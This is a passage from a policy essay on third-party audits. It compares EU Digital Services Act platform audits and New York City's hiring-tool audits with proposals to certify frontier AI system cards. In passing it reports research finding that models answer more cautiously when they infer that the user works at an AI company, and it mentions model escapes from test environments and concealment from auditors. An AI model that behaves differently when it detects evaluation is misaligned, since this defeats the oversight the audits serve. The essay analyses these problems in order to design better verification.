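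FTI did give X a negative rating on the second duty, which forbids designs that deceive users. But FTI criticised X in its summary for having no proper process to find such designs, and did not mention the blue checkmark, the subject of the Commission's case. X had let people pay for a mark that users associated with verified accounts. FTI gave X a positive rating on the third duty, which is to give researchers access to public data, but the Commission found that X had interpreted researchers' rights too narrowly and put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

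The table adds two cases in which auditors had declined to give an opinion.

| Matter | Auditor's conclusion in 2024 | Commission's position |
|---|---|---|
| X: paid checkmarks | Negative on deceptive design, for lack of a process | Breach, December 2025 |
| X: advertising archive | Positive with comments, and positive on its contents | Breach, December 2025 |
| X: data for researchers | Positive | Breach, December 2025 |
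| AliExpress: unsafe and counterfeit goods | No opinion on the duties to assess and reduce risks | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram: scam advertisements | No opinion on the duties to assess and reduce risks | Preliminary finding of breach, December 2026 |

ABC News' *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and counterfeit goods* (2026) reports the AliExpress fine. The case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is not final. European Commission officials said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risk from scam advertisements had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly risk reports. The 2024 audit gave no warning.

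Five cases are too few to estimate how often auditors miss violations, especially since the Commission chose them. Auditors also found problems that the Commission has not yet ruled on. FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative ratings on the duties to assess and reduce risks, and Albert considers it more critical than its peers. Yet even FTI passed X on two of the three duties that the Commission later found X had broken, which is worrying.

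### Auditors who decline to judge

X replaced FTI after the first audit. According to Albert, X had refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's investigation, legal uncertainty and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. Its new auditor, the accounting firm BDO, gave no conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating. Of the 19 services that had been through two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

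BDO was following a position paper by the European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms. The group says auditors should often not give a conclusion on a duty already under investigation, because the Commission may have important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

The auditors' reason has some merit, since an auditor should admit when evidence is missing. But an auditor can nearly always imagine that someone else has more evidence, and it can still report what its own tests found. The X decision also suggests that a clash with the Commission would be less serious, because the Commission treated the audit as one piece of evidence and disagreed with it. Albert cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the act permits these refusals. As of December 2025, the Commission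 had not formally addressed the question.

If auditors wait until an investigation and every appeal have ended, readers could go years without an independent opinion on the practices that worry regulators most. The same could happen in Illinois. California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over its control of experimental models, and a cautious auditor might leave that subject out of OpenAI's first Illinois audit. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring auditors to publish their test results even when they withhold a conclusion.

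### Clear duties and vague ones

Researchers' other main complaint is that auditors often had no benchmark. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticised the first reports for lacking audit criteria and for limited testing. Albert found that, for the broad duties to assess and reduce risks, auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process and whether its paperwork met the act's formal requirements.

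The act requires, for example, a new risk assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks. To fault a platform for skipping one, an auditor must decide which features meet that test. At least three auditors instead advised their clients to write a clearer policy on when to do an assessment. The platform then sets the standard for its own next audit, much as an AI developer does when it writes the framework its auditor will use.

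KPMG's figures for 2025 suggest how much the wording of a duty matters.

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, and how to contest the decision | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
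| Take effective measures to reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

An auditor can sample reported posts and count the notices that arrived late or left out required information. Where auditors could do this, they gave a negative rating in 43% of cases. On the two broad risk duties, they mostly chose the middle rating. The table doesn't prove that vague duties make auditors lenient, because platforms may really be worse at sending notices than at managing risks. That would be surprising, though, since reducing harm to elections and public health is probably harder than sending complete notices.

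A narrow duty can still be unclear. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked whether eight platforms let influencers label paid content. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors interpreted the duty differently. One auditor, FTI, wrote its own definition of reasonable assurance, "a level of comfort short of a guarantee", which leaves much room for judgement.

Auditors also depended on what platforms gave them. FTI said it could collect less evidence because X treated some information as commercially or legally privileged. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never provided it. FTI disclosed these gaps, but KPMG found that other reports did not always specify how the auditor had tested each duty, so readers often can't tell whether a positive rating came from examining the system or from reading the company's policy.

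The audit firms accept part of the criticism. KPMG attributes the many middling ratings on risk to the broad and subjective wording of the duties, and calls for more guidance. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* was more favorable about the first round, calling the combined reports and audits the most comprehensive independent analysis of the platforms so far. That may well be true, since nobody could previously make all these companies submit to an outside check.

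If auditors had to judge whether AI developers' safeguards are "adequate", they would probably give many cautious ratings unless someone first defined what adequate means for particular risks. The Commission's guidelines on minors show that a regulator can add such a benchmark later. The guidelines don't fully explain FTI's firmness with Pornhub, because FTI had already given the site a negative rating the year before.

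OpenAI will soon have such an audit. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, after OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users in the EU (Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). OpenAI has to comply by the end of December. X's first audit became public about 15 months after its duties began. If ChatGPT follows the same timetable, its first audit will appear around March 2028. The audit will cover the service's duties under the DSA but not the dangers of OpenAI's unreleased models.

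### Templates for the platforms' transparency reports

The audits also cover the platforms' transparency reports, which give figures on content moderation, such as how many posts a platform removed and why. People have long doubted these figures, and Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that the doubts led to sustained calls for a way to verify the figures.

FTI's audit of X found that the company published its first report late and that the report originally left out five months of user numbers because of a technical problem. X also gave too little detail about the accuracy of its automated moderation tools. Across all platforms, the share of negative ratings on the basic reporting duty fell from about 31% in the first round to 22% in the second. Auditors still found reports that did not match the company's internal data. Finding these mismatches is one of the clearest benefits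 of the audits, because readers could not have found them from the reports alone.

Until mid-2025, each platform chose the layout and categories of its transparency reports. A regulation that has applied since July 1, 2025 standardizes their format, content and reporting periods. The largest services must report twice a year, and they published their first reports under the regulation in early 2026.

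Those reports are easier to compare, but ranking platforms by them is not yet safe. The European Commission met platforms and national regulators on December 2, 2026 to discuss problems with the reports and with a public database of individual moderation decisions. Its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists problems with the format, violation labels and data quality, as well as inconsistencies in how companies apply the rules.

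Inconsistent labels can distort a comparison even when every figure is correct. Suppose two platforms each remove 10 million fake investment advertisements. One labels them all as fraud, while the other labels 6 million as breaches of its general advertising rules. The second platform will appear to have removed only 4 million fraudulent advertisements. A reporting template for AI developers would have the same problem if one developer counted a model's escape from a test environment as a security incident and another counted it as a failed evaluation. The template therefore needs worked examples for borderline cases, and auditors should check both the totals and how companies assign the labels.

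Totals are also hard to interpret without a figure to compare them with. TikTok said in its 2026 risk report that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Scott and Jahangir point out that it was unclear whether this was all the AI-generated content on the platform, so readers cannot tell whether TikTok found most of it or only a little.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

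New York City's Local Law 144 requires a much narrower audit with a clearer measure. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias within the year before its use. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city that the tool will be used.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most frequently selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But the city's law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

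For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5% of the sample, and notices to candidates from 13.

The study could not establish that any particular one of the 373 employers with no posted audit broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or can override a human decision. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and they don't have to tell anyone if they decide they are exempt. An employer with no posted audit may use no such software, may use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this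 situation "null compliance".

This discretion also makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but an employer with a bad result could also change how it used the tool, decide that the law no longer applied, and publish nothing.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how well the city enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part, so few have a reason to complain. Those who tried might not have got through, because the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the comptroller's test calls on the subject.

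The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. If those were real violations, a determined regulator could have found many more than the department did, even under the existing law.

In the EU, by contrast, the Commission publishes a list of the services it has designated, so a missing audit is easy to notice. KPMG, for example, reported that the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no audit by December 2025. Outsiders can then ask those services why, though the missing audits don't prove that either was late, because each service's deadline depends on when the Commission designated it. The Commission later fined Temu €200 million under the act, as Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports.

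Outsiders often can't check whether a developer is above the thresholds in the state laws on frontier AI, so if a company publishes no audit in Illinois in 2028, readers may not know whether it was exempt or ignored the law. A public register based on the statements that large developers must file in New York would work much like the EU's list. States could also require any company that trains models near the threshold to sign a yearly declaration explaining why it is exempt. A false declaration would give the attorney general a specific claim to investigate.

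## Should an audit come before publication?

X's first platform audit became public about 15 months after the company's duties began, and there could be a similar gap in Illinois between a system card and the audit that covers it. Requiring an independent body to certify the report before publication would close the gap.

No American or European law on frontier AI requires an audit before a transparency report is published. Brundage and colleagues, who make the fullest case for AI audits, don't ask for this requirement either. But their arguments, and those of other supporters of outside checks, are still relevant to whether it would be a good rule.

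### What the rule would hold back

The effect of requiring an audit before publication depends on whether the developer can release the model during the audit. California requires a transparency report at release. If that report also needed an auditor's certificate, a slow or doubtful auditor could delay the release, and the certificate would become something close to a licence to sell the model.

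Lawmakers could avoid this by letting the company release the model first and publish the report once the auditor had approved it. Customers would then use the model for weeks with no report, as they did with several models in 2025.

Some proposals would have outsiders check a model before its release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. These tests would examine the model, not the company's account of it, so a model could pass them and still come with a system card that exaggerated how well its safeguards worked.

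### The case for checking first

A false claim probably has most of its effect soon after a release, when customers choose a model and journalists describe it. A correction months later reaches fewer people and can't undo decisions already made. Anthropic's statement that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2" had been public for 83 days when METR published a more informative figure.

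Americans for Responsible Innovation expects California's SB 53 to be enforceable only in fairly egregious cases without outside verification. A prosecutor is unlikely to sue over a small exaggeration, such as a flattering adjective, but an auditor reading a draft could ask the company to change it. The group also cites the tobacco industry, which misled the public even though contrary evidence existed.

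Companies also have a conflict of interest when they judge their own work. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that listed companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit, and that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly. Some AI developers partly agree. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* quotes the statement "self-assessment is not enough" from a 2026 Anthropic policy document. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, although the bill would not require the audit to come before a company's report.

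The Boeing example is less reassuring than the commentary suggests. According to Brundage and colleagues, the American aviation regulator delegated so much work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator reported undue pressure from managers. Advance approval protects the public only if someone independent does the checking.

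The remaining argument is that a certificate lets honest companies stand out. Brundage and colleagues expect companies that pass rigorous audits to gain an advantage with governments and regulated industries. A compulsory certificate would weaken this effect, because every company on the market would have one. British companies that kept an audit after it became optional saw their credit ratings rise, probably because they had chosen to be audited. Under a compulsory rule, careful companies would stand out only if careless ones failed the audit, or if certificates came in different levels.

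### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose such a scale, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor at a higher level sees more, takes less on trust and can rule out more kinds of error. The paper gives its cost estimates with "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
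| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also samples of training and test logs, records of computing power, decision records, past incidents, and interviews with several teams | Problems outside the samples, secret training, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Also the inner workings of every model, all training data, internal messages about safety, and authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring systems, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
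| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs across all computing hardware and short-notice inspections, by several audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible with existing methods. AAL-4, the highest level, draws on arms control and might one day let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

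Only an AAL-1 audit is short enough to fit easily before a release, and at that level the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. According to the paper, AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor is likely to notice that a company has published only its favourable test results. A rule requiring a certificate before publication could therefore produce mostly weak certificates.

Brundage and colleagues would instead time each review according to its subject. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as management and security, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a shorter review, and automated monitoring would track the filters and settings that change from day to day. An auditor who already knew the company could review a new model faster than one who started a month before its release.

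### A timing example

Anthropic released four versions of Claude Opus, then its most capable line of public models, between May 2025 and February 2026. METR took 69 days to review the pilot sabotage report on the first two, from receiving the draft to publication. Suppose each model's report had needed a review of that length, starting on the day of release.

| Model | Release | Certified report | Days before the next Opus model |
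|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | July 30, 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | October 13, 2025 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | February 1, 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | April 15, 2026 | Not counted |

Readers would have had a certified report on the newest Opus model for 52 of the 259 days between the first and last releases, or 20% of the time. If Anthropic had instead held back each model until its report was certified, every release would have come about ten weeks later.

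Quicker reviews would give readers a certified report for much more of the time. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report 29 days after the report came out. If each review had taken that long, readers would have had a certified report for 172 of the 259 days, or 66%.

An auditor could also start before the release. Brundage and colleagues note that outside evaluators have rarely received a model more than a few weeks before release. If the auditor started three weeks early, a 69-day review would end 48 days after release, and the share would be 44%.

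The pilot review is an imperfect guide to how long an audit would take, because METR was doing this work for the first time and Anthropic revised its report during the review. A certifier with a deadline would probably have finished sooner, but it might also have asked fewer follow-up questions, and one of METR's follow-up questions led to its most valuable correction.

The example also leaves out Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on September 29, 2025, and Claude Haiku 4.5, released on October 15. If each had needed a 69-day review, auditors would have been working on three Anthropic models at once from November 24 to December 7. Other developers would have needed auditors in the same weeks.

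### Are there enough auditors?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, at 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies and about 12,500 workers in Britain's AI assurance sector. Few of them check frontier models for catastrophic risks, so these totals can make the shortage look less serious than it is. Even this broader group reported trouble finding people with the full range of skills.

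Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. If he is right, an accounting firm can't build such a team by retraining a few partners.

Supporters of audits reply that demand for audits will produce more auditors. Brundage and colleagues point to product-testing laboratories, which multiplied once regulators and retailers wanted their work. They propose accrediting auditors, combining specialist groups with large professional firms, and training academics to do some of the work. But they also warn that asking for more audits than the field can deliver encourages auditors to cut corners. That danger is greatest if reports must be certified before publication, because a shortage of auditors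 would then stop reports from appearing, whereas a rule that allowed later audits would lead only to a backlog of audits.

Demand for experts is already rising, because several of the largest developers may turn to the same few before the end of December to meet the White House deadline that Stan reported.

### What standard would the certifier use?

An auditor can fairly refuse a certificate only if the company could have known what it had to do to get one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) observes that the lack of technical standards for testing dangerous abilities leads assessors to use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare. The Forum represents developers, who would have to pay for the audits, but independent researchers mostly agree with it on this.

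The UK government reached a similar conclusion when it considered certifying the methods that assurance firms use. It warned that certification might imply an expert consensus that does not exist, and that certified methods would be harder to update. It also cited a security certification scheme where approval took six months to a year on average. The government judged that the market was not yet mature enough to get the full benefits of certification, and chose to start by developing a profession of AI auditors. It did not consider certifying companies' transparency reports, some of which would be simpler to check than an entire audit method.

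Brundage and colleagues answer that standards can fix the goals of an audit and leave the methods open. For example, a rule could require testers to make a serious effort to bring out a model's full ability, without naming a test that will be obsolete in a year. This is sensible when the auditor writes a reasoned opinion, but less satisfactory when the auditor can block publication, because two auditors could both follow the rule and still reach opposite decisions on the same report. The company would then need a way to appeal, which would take more time.

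### Security, capture and cost

An auditor working before release needs access to a model and its documents when they are most valuable to competitors and thieves. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants assessors to get only "the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues favour deeper access under strict controls, such as using company-owned laptops, working on the premises, and dividing the most sensitive material among several auditors. Software that lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights has worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

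Chiodo thinks the emphasis on data is misplaced. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Granting interviews is also less risky than sharing model weights, although it takes up the time of staff who are preparing a release.

Closer access can lead to capture, in which auditors come to see things as the company does. In September, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Amodei would let the evaluators publish their findings and would forbid Anthropic to redact a result just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects decisions about redaction to be political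 and commercial.

Financial dependence, like friendship, can make an auditor lenient. Tech Policy Press warns that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they examine. Certification before publication could make this worse. A developer with a launch date would want an auditor known for quick approval, because each week of delay could cost it far more than the audit.

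According to Fathom, Anthropic's policy document proposes licences, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. The Gujarat experiment gives this approach some support, since auditors there reported more accurately when a central fund paid them and someone rechecked their work. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells the kind of accredited assurance she writes about, so it could gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Brundage and colleagues want an official "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's credentials, similar to the board that inspects American accounting firms.

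Fees are a weaker objection for large developers. Six AAL-1 audits a year would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million, which is at most 0.72% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the state laws. A startup with $10 million in revenue would spend 18% to 36% of its revenue on the same audits, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some small companies might abandon a product rather than pay. Requiring audits only above a revenue threshold would spare small companies the expense.

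### Would readers trust the certificate too much?

Bogen (2025) warns in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* adds that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. A company sued after a disaster could point to its certificate, even if the auditor had checked only dates and totals. The concern is reasonable, because X's auditor passed the company on two duties that the European Commission later found it had broken.

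An auditor who tests an AI model before release may see slightly better behaviour than the public will, a difficulty that financial auditors don't face. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that frontier models behave differently depending on who they infer the user is. The models tended to answer more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer showed that they had identified the user.

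Chiodo concludes that auditors must sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. That is much easier after release, when there are real conversations to sample. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such sampling can't reveal a new problem before it happens. Both points are sound, and together they count against relying on a single audit, before or after publication.

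To reduce false confidence, Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit report state its level of assurance, what it left out and why. The company could publish a summary, but the auditor would have to confirm that it was fair. Illinois has no such requirement.

### Four designs compared

A legislature that wants more reliable reports has at least four options.

| Design | Closest example | What readers have on release day | Main weakness |
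|---|---|---|---|
| Publish without an audit | California and New York | The company's report | Errors stand unless someone happens to notice them |
| Publish marked "unaudited" and audit later | Illinois from 2028, though without the label | The company's report, with a warning and a date for the audit | The correction comes after many readers have acted |
| Certify before publication | Annual accounts of listed companies | A certified report, or no report yet | Delay, and pressure on the auditor to approve quickly |
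| Have a public body check | The EU's AI Office, which receives a full report | The company's public summary | The check depends on the body's staff, budget and political support |

The second design would require only small additions to the Illinois law. Lawmakers would have to require the label, set a deadline for the audit, and make the developer attach the result to the original report. Readers would get the information at once and know how far to trust it. But the label would be of little use to someone who saw only a headline, and a developer could still benefit from a false claim for months.

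A public body has a clear advantage over private auditors because it doesn't need the developer's business. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, with Scott Singer as lead writer, predicts that many governments will want to be confident that a model has been appropriately tested for safety before they allow its deployment. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can do most of the auditing, since they struggle to match private salaries and keep up with new methods. Their own staffing figures partly weaken this argument, because the British government's institute is larger than METR and Apollo Research combined. They also worry about concentrating power and about politically motivated investigations. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, with governments setting minimum requirements and punishing negligence.

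### How company accounts mix the two

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens AI auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison is useful for deciding when an audit should happen, because listed American companies publish some reports without first having them audited.

A company must have its annual accounts fully audited before filing them with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. The largest companies have 60 days after the end of the year to file their annual accounts, but only 40 days after the end of a quarter to file quarterly ones, which they normally label "unaudited". An outside accountant must review the quarterly figures before filing, but mainly by questioning managers and looking for unusual numbers. Many companies announce their annual results in a press release before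 the auditor has finished.

Investors thus get lightly checked figures every quarter and a thorough audit once a year. If the annual audit uncovers an error in an earlier quarter's figures, the company may have to correct them. A manager tempted to inflate the spring results knows that an auditor will examine the whole year's records the following winter.

AI developers could follow the same pattern. They would release each system card with its model after a short review, marking the card as unaudited, and would publish an annual report on the whole company only after a full audit. If one firm did both checks, a reviewer who had spent months in the company's records would be quicker to notice a strange result in a new system card. Brundage and colleagues similarly compare system cards to financial statements, and a developer's safety and security measures to internal controls.

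The parallel with financial reporting fails for the worst risks. An investor who relied on a false quarterly report can sue for the loss. Nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe in the same way, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them. There is a strong argument for a check before release if releasing a model could do irreversible harm. That check needs to cover the decision to release the model, and certifying the system card would be a poor substitute.

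### What an auditor could certify within days

A single audit deadline doesn't suit every kind of statement in a system card. The Frontier Model Forum separates three kinds of confirmation. In replication testing, an assessor reruns a company's test. In a methodology review, specialists check whether the test measures what the company says it measures. A holistic review covers the whole argument, from the evidence to the conclusion that a model is safe enough.

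The times below are rough estimates for an auditor who already has access, except for the last, which comes from METR's pilot review.

| Statement in the report | How an auditor could check it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Training used a stated number of operations | Redo the calculation from data-centre records | Days |
| The model scored 60% with one attempt per question | Compare the figure with the test logs and rerun a sample | Days |
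| The company ran every test its framework requires before release | Match dated records to the framework | Days |
| A safeguard covers every channel | Send test requests through a sample of channels | One or two weeks |
| The test measures an ability that would help someone build a weapon | Have specialists review its design | Weeks |
| The risk is low | Examine the whole argument, question staff and look for contrary evidence | About ten weeks |

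Certification before publication is reasonable for the first three rows. The auditor needs no new science, the answers are mostly yes or no, and a company with good records should lose little time. The Forum cautions that exact replication can be expensive and that a model's answers vary from run to run. It says assessors usually focus on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. Doing the same here would help keep the check short.

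A certificate is a poor fit for the items in the last two rows, however quickly it is issued. Experts disagree about these items, and a firm deadline would push the auditor towards whatever answer was easiest to defend. Readers would learn more from a signed opinion with reasons, published later, than from an early certificate.

Some factual statements are less simple than they look. For example, Anthropic had to revise its first answer to METR about training pressure on its models' written reasoning. An auditor with only a week might have accepted that first answer.

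The hardest thing for an auditor to confirm quickly is that the company has left nothing out, such as a test that went badly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors register their own test plans before seeing any results. If developers likewise gave the auditor a dated list of planned tests, the auditor could compare it with the finished report in an afternoon. A company could still run tests in secret first and register only those it expected to pass, so the annual audit would need to search the computing records for unlisted tests.

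A certificate for the facts alone would also have to name the model version and safety settings it covers. Brundage and colleagues propose that assurance lapse or drop to a lower level when the company makes a material change, until an auditor has reviewed the system again. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.
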